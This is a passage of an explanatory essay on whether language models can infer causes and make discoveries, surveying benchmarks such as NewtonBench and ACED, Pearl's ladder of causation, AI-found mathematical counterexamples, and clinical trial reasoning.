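The models underestimated large changes, the opposite of GPT-4's error in social science. More reasoning raised Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 to 0.49, which would be surprising if the model were only recalling answers. But the tasks came from old public competitions, so the models had probably learned from discussions of what works on them. The researchers had also asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, and the descriptions may sometimes have made this obvious. Opus 5.5's R² ranged from 0.94 for detecting toxic comments to 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

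Results in the natural sciences are less encouraging. *SciPredict* (2026) tested models on 405 questions about the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The models were right about 20% of the time, however confident they were. Human experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they judged unpredictable without doing the experiment to about 80% on those they judged predictable. The models therefore could not reliably tell which results follow from existing knowledge.

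One possible reason the fields differ is that people write constantly about how other people react, but seldom about any particular chemical reaction. A model can combine clues from many documents, but only if someone has recorded them. Bickley similarly expects simulated survey participants to be least reliable for groups poorly represented online and for issues that have only just emerged.

A small amount of new data can make up for some of what the training text lacks. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) gave five language models 100 examples from each of six datasets released after the models' training cut-offs. The models' predictions had R² values between 0.76 and 0.90, compared with 0.83 to 0.85 for the three best conventional machine-learning programs. The paper attributes the models' performance to the meaning of the variables' names. For instance, if a table of bike rentals has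 a column called "rainfall", a language model can predict fewer trips on wet days before it processes the numbers.

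## Giving a language model raw data and experiments

On The Peterman Pod, Pearl proposed a test of whether an AI system can act as an automated scientist. He would give it raw data on patients, smoking and cancer, and some experiments to run. He expects today's language models to fail unless they have articles from the Internet.

The test requires the system to work from raw data and to have done no prior reading. Human scientists often work from raw data, but they have all read other people's work first. An epidemiologist who studies smoking has spent years learning about lungs, tumours and statistics from other people. Pearl credits his start in science to high-school teachers who taught discoveries in chronological order and explained what each discoverer had known.

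Pearl's example of learning without reading is a baby in a crib, who plays with toys until it works out that the green ones make a noise and the yellow ones don't. The baby learns by intervening, which gives it better evidence than watching would. Pearl thinks it also has curiosity and a causal template from birth. When his interviewer suggested a robot that plays with toys at random and feeds the results to a language model, Pearl agreed that this system could make discoveries, but worried that it might try to turn people into its pets.

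Developers train language models on text, so researchers can't study one that hasn't read anything. They can instead give it problems whose answers aren't in any text. *PhysGym*, a set of simulated physics problems, also varies how much background the model receives about each problem, but this doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

### Causes from stated correlations

Corr2Cause, a benchmark from 2023, gives the model a list of correlations instead of data. A question might state that A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, and ask whether A directly causes C. The answer is yes, because the only causal graph that fits has arrows from A and B into C. If A and B were also correlated with each other, but independent once C was held fixed, the answer would be no, because C might be causing A. The variables are letters, so knowing about the world doesn't help.

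Language models did badly at first. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that 17 of them scored close to guessing on the benchmark, which has more than 200,000 questions. Training on the questions helped, but the skill was fragile. One network's score fell from 95 to 55 when researchers reworded the questions. (These are F1 scores, which reach 100 only if a model accepts every valid conclusion and no invalid ones.)

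Models that reason step by step do much better. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) reports an F1 score of 29 for GPT-4, compared with 20 for guessing. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66 with a single prompt that outlined a standard causal discovery algorithm, and 84 when the researchers split the algorithm into four prompts. Both models are now old, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

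But the researchers told o3-mini which method to use, and the questions present the correlations as exact facts and allow no hidden common causes. Someone with a table of patients has to estimate the correlations from a limited sample and worry about what the table leaves out. Corr2Cause therefore tests whether a model can deduce causes once other people have dealt with those problems.

### Altered laws of physics

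*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) changes the laws of physics so that a model can't answer by recalling them. For example, gravity might weaken with distance to the power of 1.5 instead of the square. The researchers derived 108 altered laws from 12 real ones and put each into three experimental settings, for a total of 324 tasks. In the easiest setting, a model studying gravity chooses two masses and a distance, and receives the force. In the hardest, it might have to work out the law from the motion of an orbiting body, using other equations that the researchers supply.

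| Model | All tasks | Most altered laws, measured directly | Most altered laws, inside a complex system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 1% | 1% |
| o4-mini | 48% | 53% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 69% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 88% | 40% |

GPT-5 did far better than the transformer trained only on orbits, which produced five different nonsensical force laws. GPT-5's task was easier because it could choose the masses and distances and, in the easiest setting, observe the force itself. It had also learned from text that physical laws tend to consist of products and powers of a few quantities. This assumption helped it find laws that no text contains.

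Small random errors in the measurements also sharply reduced accuracy. Letting models run Python code raised GPT-4.1's score from 6% to 19% but lowered o4-mini's from 48% to 45%. Zheng and colleagues think the stronger models used the code to fine-tune the first decent formula they found instead of looking further for a better one.

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) classifies the errors that a small recent model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, made in 243 attempts at NewtonBench tasks. In 25% of attempts, the model made claims that its own data didn't support, for example by misreading results or making them up. In 17%, it considered too narrow a range of explanations. In 16%, it recognised that the evidence contradicted its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis.

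Yu and colleagues then added a procedure that makes the model compare several hypotheses, record the evidence for and against each, and review the whole record before answering. This raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score from 47% to 61% and cut the share of attempts in which it kept a contradicted hypothesis to under 10%. The model had not changed, so part of its difficulty was in keeping track of evidence. The procedure helped less on *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a benchmark where the model has to infer a hidden force law from the movements of particles. Even with the procedure, the best of three small models solved only 15% of these problems on its first try.

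### Better formulas for real data

Invented laws may be easier to find than real ones, which have to fit messy measurements. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 118 problems from current research in six disciplines. In one version of the test, the model receives an existing dataset, analyses it with Python and proposes a formula. The researchers compare this formula's predictions on withheld data with those of the best published formula.

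They also tested whether the models already knew the published formulas, by describing only the variables and asking for each formula. All fourteen models could write down the formula for 11 of the problems, and none could for 46. GPT-6 beat the best published formula on 36% of the 11 well-known problems and 59% of the 46 unknown ones. Famous formulas may be harder to improve, but GPT-6 evidently did not depend on recalling a formula, and on many problems it got more out of the data than the published formulas captured.

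A formula that predicts more accurately isn't always more scientifically sound. On a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in accuracy, the more accurate one met more of the field's scientific requirements only 54% of the time, counting ties as half.

Models also didn't always submit the best formula they had found. On a scale where the best published formula scores 0.5 and perfect predictions score 1, GPT-5.4-mini's final answers scored on average 0.14 below the best formula it had found in the same attempt. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was 0.03 to 0.04.

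In the other version of the test, the researchers add new terms to a published formula and hide the result in a simulator that the model can query. For instance, they added a term for energy lost over distance to a formula for how strongly an earthquake shakes the ground. Recovery of the published part averaged 92% across the fourteen models on the well-known problems and 61% on the unknown ones. Recovery of the complete law was 12% to 13% regardless of how well known the formula was. Reading thus helped the models recover the published formula but not the complete law.

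GPT-6 did much better than average, recovering the complete law in 42% of all problems and 39% of the unknown ones. Pearl told Mackenzie in 2023 that science advances by making small changes to existing theories, as Einstein did to Newton's, and that no machine could yet do this, although he could imagine how one might. GPT-6 can often do a modest version of this task, finding the extra term in an altered formula.

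### Networks trained on simulated causal systems

In NewtonBench and in Huang and colleagues' simulator, the model sets the inputs itself, so no confounder can influence them. Hospital records offer no such protection. Do-PFN and CausalPFN, two networks from 2025, are designed to estimate the effects of treatments from observational tables. Their developers trained them on simulated data instead of text, roughly as follows:

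1. A program invents a causal system at random, including which variables affect which and how strongly.
2. It generates a table of observational records from that system.
3. It intervenes on the treatment in the same system and notes what happens to the outcome.
4. The network receives the table and learns to predict the result of the intervention.

After training on a great many systems, the network can estimate the treatment's effect from a new table without further training. Its estimates rely on both the table and the assumptions about the world built into the program that generates the systems. This is consistent with the theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues, which implies that observational data alone almost never determine the effects of interventions.

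In the invented hospital described earlier, the drug lowered deaths by 7.5 percentage points if the table's first column recorded how ill patients were on arrival, but raised them by 9 points if it recorded a complication of the drug. If the program invents both kinds of hospital equally often, and both produce such tables equally often, a perfectly trained network will give each interpretation a probability of one half. Its average estimate will be that the drug raises deaths by about 0.8 points. If the program instead invents the kind where the drug lowers deaths nine times as often as the other, the average becomes a reduction of about 5.9 points. The table is the same in both cases, and adding a million patients would not change either estimate.

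CausalPFN was trained only on systems without hidden confounders, so its estimates depend on the user's data having none either. Do-PFN's training includes systems with hidden confounders, so it can learn to give less certain estimates when a table fits several explanations. Neither network was trained on articles, so both come closer than a chatbot to Pearl's requirement of no prior reading. But the people who wrote the simulators still chose which kinds of causal system the networks were trained on.

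### Fifteen experiments on a failing system

The closest match to Pearl's test is a benchmark by Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*. An AI agent receives a report that a system, such as a greenhouse, a data centre or a hospital ward, has started to perform badly. It can choose from about 25 controls and 26 measurements, and it gets 15 experiments. In each experiment, it either records 400 cases as they are or changes any combination of controls and observes 400 new cases. It can analyse the results with Python. It then recommends a fix and explains the cause.

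The controls have realistic names and units, but the researchers assign their causal roles at random. In the simulated greenhouse, fertiliser may do nothing and an obscure valve setting may have a large effect. A model therefore can't rely on what it learned from articles about greenhouses, though it can still use what it knows about running experiments. The data are also misleading in one of nine ways, so a fix chosen from correlations alone will usually fail.

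A fix counts as successful if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement of the best possible fix. GPT-6 Astra found a successful fix in 53% of cases. The table shows how the three leading models did on five of the nine kinds of system. The GPT figures come from only six systems of each kind, tried three times each, so they are rough.

| Why the system is hard to fix | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
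|---|---|---|---|
| Only one control affects the hidden cause | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| Two separate causes both need fixing | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| A treatment helps one group and harms another | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The second row resembles the problem that TWICE, the model trained on intensive-care records, got wrong. TWICE predicted that potassium chloride would help patients with high potassium. GPT-6 Astra overcame such misleading correlations more often than not, because it could test them by changing a control.

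Explaining the cause was harder than fixing the system. GPT-6 Astra fixed the system and correctly explained the cause in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models did both in less than 4%.

Chen and colleagues traced where the investigations went wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 tested by itself a control that mattered in 59% of cases, and did so in the helpful direction in only 44%. The two GPT models did both in almost 90% of cases, but about half of their investigations never tried a fix that worked, usually because they missed the right dose or a second control. Once a model had tried a working fix, it recommended that fix 95% of the time.

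These results count against Pearl's expectation that a language model could not be an automated scientist without articles to draw on, since GPT-6 Astra could not have learned from any article which control to change. But they are less impressive beside a simple script that Chen and colleagues wrote for comparison. The script takes one set of measurements, ranks the controls by how closely they correlate with the outcome, and tests them. It fixed about 51% of the systems, almost as many as GPT-6 Astra, though it was poor at explaining the cause. Since the script is not a scientist, its success suggests that fixing many of these systems depends mostly on the experiments and on whoever thought of the strategy.

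The comparison was somewhat unfair to the language models. The script kept all its data, but the models could see only the latest result and their own notes unless they reanalysed the stored data with code. When the researchers let GPT-6 Astra see its whole history, the share of systems it both fixed and explained rose from 41% to 56%.

In a companion test, each question specifies which causal relation or decision the agent should investigate. Claude Opus 5.5 got 94% of these questions right with its best setup and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90%, although Gemini had almost never repaired a system. Models that guessed without data got between 38% and 58%. For Gemini at least, deciding what to investigate seems much harder than investigating it. Investigating may be the harder part for GPT-6 Astra, which got at most 77%, though it had only four turns to answer each question.

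### Learning from experiments

Pearl explained to Mackenzie why he put reinforcement learning at only "level one and three-fourths" of his ladder. By playing many games, a chess program can find out that one move leads to checkmate more often than another. But he said it can't infer anything about a third move it hasn't tried, or predict what two actions will do together when it has tried them only separately. He thinks it needs a causal model to do that.

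His point about untried moves is true of a program that only keeps a table of moves and results. But a program that learns general features of good positions can judge a move it has never made, and a model that recovers a force law can predict the force at any distance. His point about combinations has held up better. GPT-6 Astra could often find two controls that work together, but it almost never repaired a system whose fault had two separate causes.

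In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to make Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, better at choosing experiments. Each experiment changed how a small language model was built or trained, trained it from scratch, and measured how well it predicted text.

The researchers estimate that running every proposal would have cost more than $16 million, because a typical course of reinforcement learning would need 25,600 proposals and each would take about 45 hours of computing on one chip. To avoid this expense, they had a second language model predict how well each proposal would work, guided by the results of 100 real experiments. They occasionally ran some of the proposals it rated highest and added the real results to its records.

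They then tested the trained model on tasks that were not part of its training, and carried out its proposals. The table gives the results for standard language models, which predict text one token at a time. Improvements are in thousandths of a bit per byte of text.

| Source of the proposals | Average improvement | Proposals that made the model worse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before this training | −7.9 | 70% |
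| GPT-6-sol | 6.5 | 53% |
| GPT-6-sol, shown 300 earlier results | 6.2 | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after this training | 17.1 | 39% |

Qwen3.8-27B's ideas usually did harm before training, but afterwards they beat GPT-6-sol's by a wide margin. The improvement could not have come from copying articles, because GPT-6-sol had presumably read similar ones, and showing GPT-6-sol 300 real results did not make its ideas better on average.

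The real experiments were essential. When Lin and colleagues stopped adding new results, the model that predicted outcomes eventually ranked proposals worse than chance, because the proposals had become too different from the experiments in its records. This is a good example of Pearl's worry about summaries, because a system that relies on a fixed record of past findings can be useful at first and then mislead once the research moves on.

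People still did much of the work. Lin and colleagues chose the tasks, selected the first 300 experiments from a library of known techniques, and decided what counted as an improvement. Qwen3.8-27B decided what to try next, and another language model turned its proposals into code. The experiments ran entirely on computers, where results come back in hours and anyone can repeat them exactly. Trials of a cancer drug would take years and could not supply this much feedback.

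### Models that know only the past

Researchers have to train a language model on some text, but they could use only text written before a discovery and then test whether the model can make the discovery itself. This would be a better test than an invented law of physics, because the discovery would be real and people would have made it after much the same reading. It would also be difficult to run, because far less text survives from earlier centuries than developers now use for training, and a modern preface or a wrongly dated document could reveal the discovery.

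Felin and Holweg, in *Theory Is All You Need*, use a thought experiment to argue that language models cannot produce new knowledge. They imagine a language model in 1633, trained on everything written up to then. Most of its text would say that the sun goes round the earth, so it would dismiss Galileo's view as a delusion. It might also endorse astrology, which the eminent astronomer Tycho Brahe had promoted. They argue that such a model can judge whether a claim is true only by how often people have written it.

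Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that people would never fly, because no bird heavier than about 50 pounds could. The physicist Lord Kelvin and the astronomer Simon Newcomb also thought it impossible. The German gliding pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in a crash in 1896. In 1903, the New York Times estimated that a flying machine was one million to ten million years away. A model that summarised what experts had written would have advised the Wright brothers to give up, but they flew that December.

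Felin and Holweg conclude that discovery requires people to hold beliefs that go beyond the evidence, or even against it, and then to look for new evidence that supports them. They argue that a language model can only draw on past data. They admit that they picked the example with hindsight. Many inventors have believed just as stubbornly in perpetual motion, and in their case the experts were right.

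The example is a reason to be careful about asking a language model whether something is possible. Jia and colleagues found that the models they tested were more likely to accept a false medical claim when a larger share of their training text supported it, so a model trained on text from 1900 might well have agreed with Kelvin. But LeConte and Kelvin made the same mistake after reading the same texts, and physicists still make discoveries, so the mistake doesn't show that language models can't.

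Besides the experts' verdict, the written record included Lilienthal's notes and data, which the Wright brothers studied to find out why earlier attempts had failed. They then tested model wings in a wind tunnel and found that some of the published figures were wrong. A language model could have read the same notes, and it would have been more useful to ask it which measurements to check than whether people would ever fly. A fair test of Felin and Holweg's argument would require giving a model trained on text from before 1900 access to a wind tunnel too.

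## What the distinction means for AI capabilities

If language models only summarise what people have written, that may limit how capable they can become. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that it does, because new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond what people now understand and "cannot be captured by existing human data". David Silver led the development of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning.

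### The ceiling argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model learns only from what people have written.
2. What people have written contains no more than they knew.
3. A model cannot put out more than its training text contains.
4. So without new data, language models cannot know more than people already do.

Developers no longer train models only on human writing. Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using a program that checks proofs. They therefore think the ceiling on capabilities applies only to systems that imitate people, and that a system can get past it by acting and observing the results.

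The argument is weaker than it looks even for text alone. Each author may write down only what they know, but nobody has read everything. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that papers on fish oil reported that it makes blood less viscous, while other papers reported unusually viscous blood in patients with Raynaud's syndrome, in which fingers turn white and numb in the cold. Nobody had published the suggestion that fish oil might help these patients.

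Claude did something similar with the Riemann zeta function. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the function's important zeros lie on a particular line. Anthropic reports that Claude raised this to 67.2% by combining results from two sets of researchers with a paper from 2000. (According to the Riemann hypothesis, all of them lie on it.)

Combining many people's judgments can also remove their mistakes. If three doctors each diagnose correctly 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on chess games by players rated no higher than 1000, and it played at about 1500 when it chose only the most likely moves. But averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone shares, such as the old belief that hormone therapy protects the heart.

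The claim that a model cannot put out more than its text contains has an exact counterpart in information theory, called the data-processing inequality. Let W be a fact about the world, T the training text and A the model's answer. If the model has no other contact with the world, then

I(W; A) ≤ I(W; T)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose a new drug either works or doesn't, and everything published so far would read the same in both cases. No amount of reasoning about the text can then reveal which is true.

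But the inequality limits a model to what the text implies, which can be far more than anyone has worked out. It imposes no limit in mathematics, where the axioms determine whether a proof exists and finding one takes reasoning rather than more data. The ceiling argument therefore holds only for questions that reasoning can't settle without a new measurement.

### Three counterexamples in mathematics

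In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A cleverly rescaled grid does better, with

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could avoid this. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

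Most mathematicians had agreed with Erdős, so a model that averaged their opinions would have agreed too. This model spent most of its recorded reasoning trying to build a counterexample. It succeeded by replacing the ordinary grid with more complicated number systems from algebraic number theory. Specialists in that field knew the tools but had not expected them to matter for a question about points in a plane. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who had briefly looked for a counterexample himself, told Scientific American that AIs "can play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians.

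The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps whose coordinates are polynomials. Suppose such a map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. The conjecture says that it can't send two distant points to the same place either. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the map. It sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

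(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

A reader can check by hand that the map in the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). A longer calculation shows that the map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so neighbouring points stay apart. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, Terence Tao points out that 1,329 coefficients have to vanish for the determinant to be constant, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

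The third result concerns linear operators. In a space with finitely many dimensions, every complex linear operator maps at least one line through the origin into itself, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether something similar holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, with any closed subspace other than zero and the whole space allowed in place of the line. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a counterexample that an internal Claude model had found. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes rebuilding the formal proof from scratch and passing it through three separate proof checkers.

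No training document contained these answers, so a language model can discover things its sources had not worked out. The results don't affect Pearl's claim that correlations alone do not yield causes, because none of the problems involves data or causes. They also don't show that a model could find a drug's effect by reasoning alone.

All three results are also counterexamples, which need only one successful construction. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, was relieved to learn that OpenAI's model had disproved Erdős's conjecture rather than proved it. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, asked whether the result had improved anyone's understanding of geometry and answered with "a moderated yes". Gowers doubted that AI would stay limited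 to such results, and bet that its progress in mathematics would not plateau soon.

### Research without an answer key

A program can check a proof, and it can also measure progress toward some other research goals. Silver and Sutton suggest that a system looking for stronger materials could be rewarded according to the tensile strength that a simulator reports. But choosing which problem to work on, or picking out the key finding from a set of results, takes judgment that no program can check in the same way. Developers can ask people to rate the model's choices instead, but Silver and Sutton warn that a model trained on ratings can't discover strategies that the raters undervalue.

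### Why medicine is different

A model can't deduce from published papers whether an untested drug will save lives. Someone has to give it to patients and count the deaths. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting that a drug cuts deaths from 10% to 8%, at the usual 5% significance threshold. The number of patients they need in each group is about

7.8 × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92] / (0.10 − 0.08)²

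which is roughly 3,200. If the deaths they care about occur over five years, the trial takes at least five years, however intelligent the system that designed it.

Better reasoning could still reduce the number of trials. If one candidate drug in ten works, researchers need ten trials on average to find one that does. If a model's choice of candidates raised that to one in five, they would need five. OpenAI expects the abilities behind its geometry proof to be useful in biology and medicine, and this is one way that could happen.

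Silver and Sutton propose that AI systems gather medical data themselves. A health assistant could recommend changes to a person's routine, then learn from their resting heart rate, sleep and activity. Such data could avoid the hidden confounders in hospital records. If the assistant chooses each recommendation using only recorded information and some randomness, an analyst can adjust for everything that influenced the choice. But the analysis would give the effect of recommending exercise, which is smaller than the effect of exercising if many people ignore the advice.

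The quickest signals to collect may also be the wrong ones to reward. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial in the late 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign. An AI system rewarded for steady heart rhythms would have learned to prescribe these drugs, even though more patients died on them than on a placebo.

### Three questions about one patient

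A doctor deciding whether to give dexamethasone to a man on a ventilator with COVID-19 might first want to know what researchers have found out about the drug. A language model is well suited to this question because the evidence is in trial reports. Its answer can include the RECOVERY trial's finding that the drug cut the death rate among ventilated patients by 36% compared with usual care. Hospital records would be a worse source, since TWICE, the model trained on them, largely missed this effect. The main dangers are unpublished trials and false claims in the training text, so the doctor should ask for the trial report and check it.

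She might also want to know what will probably happen to this patient. Let h be his record so far. The question is about

P(death | h)

which is on the first level of Pearl's ladder of causation. Trial reports give only averages for broad groups, so a model trained on the records of many similar patients should do better. As with the pneumonia patients who had asthma, the forecast applies only if doctors keep treating such patients as before.

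To choose a treatment, she needs to compare two second-level quantities:

P(death | h, do(dexamethasone)) and P(death | h, do(no dexamethasone))

She can't get these from the trial or the records alone, but she can combine the two. Suppose the model trained on the records forecasts a 30% risk of death. If many of the patients in the records received dexamethasone, the 30% already includes some of the drug's benefit, so she can't simply multiply it by 0.64 and conclude that the drug would lower the risk to 19%.

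Suppose 80% of similar patients received it, regardless of how ill they were. If r is the risk without the drug, then

0.8 × 0.64r + 0.2r = 0.30

so r is about 42%, and the risk with the drug is about 27%. The drug would therefore lower this man's risk by about 15 percentage points.

This calculation assumes that dexamethasone reduces every ventilated patient's risk in the same proportion. RECOVERY found no benefit for patients who didn't need oxygen, so the proportion varies between groups. A larger trial could measure the effect in narrower groups, but it couldn't measure the effect in one man.

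A language model that had access to both the trial report and a model trained on records could do all of this, including the algebra. The quality of its answer would depend more on whether anyone had run the trial than on whether it had learned from text or from records.

### Competing routes to more capable AI

Some researchers accept that language models learn from human summaries and don't regard this as a defect. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies*, compare these models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which also let people use information that others have gathered. They expect the models to have large effects on society but think it is misleading to treat them as intelligent agents. The comparison works well for a doctor who asks a model what researchers know about a drug, but badly for the unit distance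 problem, where a model disproved a conjecture instead of retrieving a known result. A defender of the comparison could reply that the model recombined what mathematicians had written, but mathematicians also build their proofs by recombining earlier work.

In *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), the robot-learning researcher Sergey Levine asks why models that predict text have become much better at reasoning than models that predict video, even though video contains far more information about the physical world. He argues that text records the products of human thought, so a network that predicts it recovers some of the thinking. If he is right, language models should be good at skills that people have already demonstrated in writing, and worse at learning new things directly from experience. Results on the discovery benchmarks fit this fairly well. GPT-6 Astra could run experiments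 on an unfamiliar system, but it repaired only slightly more systems than a simple script did.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, argues that language models never acquire proper world models. He means stable internal representations that a system keeps up to date, such as a chess program's record of which piece is on which square. His main evidence is that chatbots can recite the rules of chess but make illegal moves. In a test he cites, OpenAI's o3 made one within four to six moves. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, a post from July 2026, reports that leading models still sometimes make illegal moves.

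Marcus also wrote in Communications of the ACM that nobody would "solve physics" with systems that can't manage the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle. AI has not solved physics, but the counterexamples of 2026 suggest that failures on simple puzzles poorly predict how models do on hard problems.

*Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) gives more examples of this unevenness. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on a difficult American mathematics contest for high-school students, but less than 75% on one for third and fourth graders. Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, thinks this happens because developers hope world models will emerge from prediction, whereas the brains of people and even mice are built to form them from the start. In the systems he proposes, a language model translates a question into a small program that represents the situation and its uncertainties,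 and a separate method calculates the answer. The unevenness seems to persist, since the report of illegal chess moves came out in the same month as the Jacobian counterexample. But Tenenbaum's alternative exists mostly as small prototypes, so nobody knows whether it would avoid the problem at scale.

The neural network researcher Yann LeCun wants machines to learn models of the world instead of having people build them in. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argues that much common sense never appears in text. He proposes training networks on video and other sensory data to predict an abstract description of what comes next, without the unpredictable details. The mathematics results don't test his argument, since the mathematics requires no knowledge of how objects behave.

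LeCun has also argued in lectures that language models must fail at long tasks because their errors accumulate, and Alaswad and colleagues repeat the argument. If each token is acceptable with probability p, a text of n tokens contains no mistakes with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.999 and n = 10,000, that probability is about 1 in 22,000. But the argument holds only if a model can never recover from a mistake. Models that reason step by step can correct their mistakes, and their success with long mathematical arguments suggests that they often do.

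A learned world model wouldn't automatically solve the medical problem either. It predicts the next state from the current state and an action, so it appears to predict the effect of an intervention. But Alaswad and colleagues acknowledge that it may still learn false causes if its data are purely observational. One trained on hospital records could therefore learn, as TWICE did, that potassium chloride helps patients with high potassium.

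Silver and Sutton's predictions have been more accurate. They expected systems to make discoveries by learning from real-world results, and a trained model's proposals for improving small language models became much better once real experiments guided its training. But they also said existing human data couldn't provide new theorems, and the proof about unit distances relied heavily on published number theory. Experience seems to have added to what models learn from text more than it has replaced it. Silver and Sutton also say that a system without real-world feedback will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge", which is too strong for mathematics but reasonable for medicine.

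Other researchers expect larger models, reinforcement learning and tools to be enough. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that predicting text might take a model beyond human ability. He said a good enough model could work out what someone wiser than any living person would do, even though no such person had written anything.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) explains how text prediction could teach a model about actions. For example, a laboratory report might say that a chemist heated blue crystals and they turned white. A model can better predict the word "white" if it knows what heating does to the crystals. If the report gives the colour change first, the model can better predict "heated" if it can infer the action from its result. Knowing what to do next helps it predict the chemist's next step.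 Zhu adds that training through interaction can strengthen what a model learns this way.

This group can cite the unit distance proof, which came from a general-purpose model that OpenAI had not trained specifically for mathematics. But the proof does not show that text prediction alone would have been enough, because developers also train such models on tasks with checkable answers. The group's expectation is hardest to test in medicine, where a clinical trial is often the tool a model needs most.
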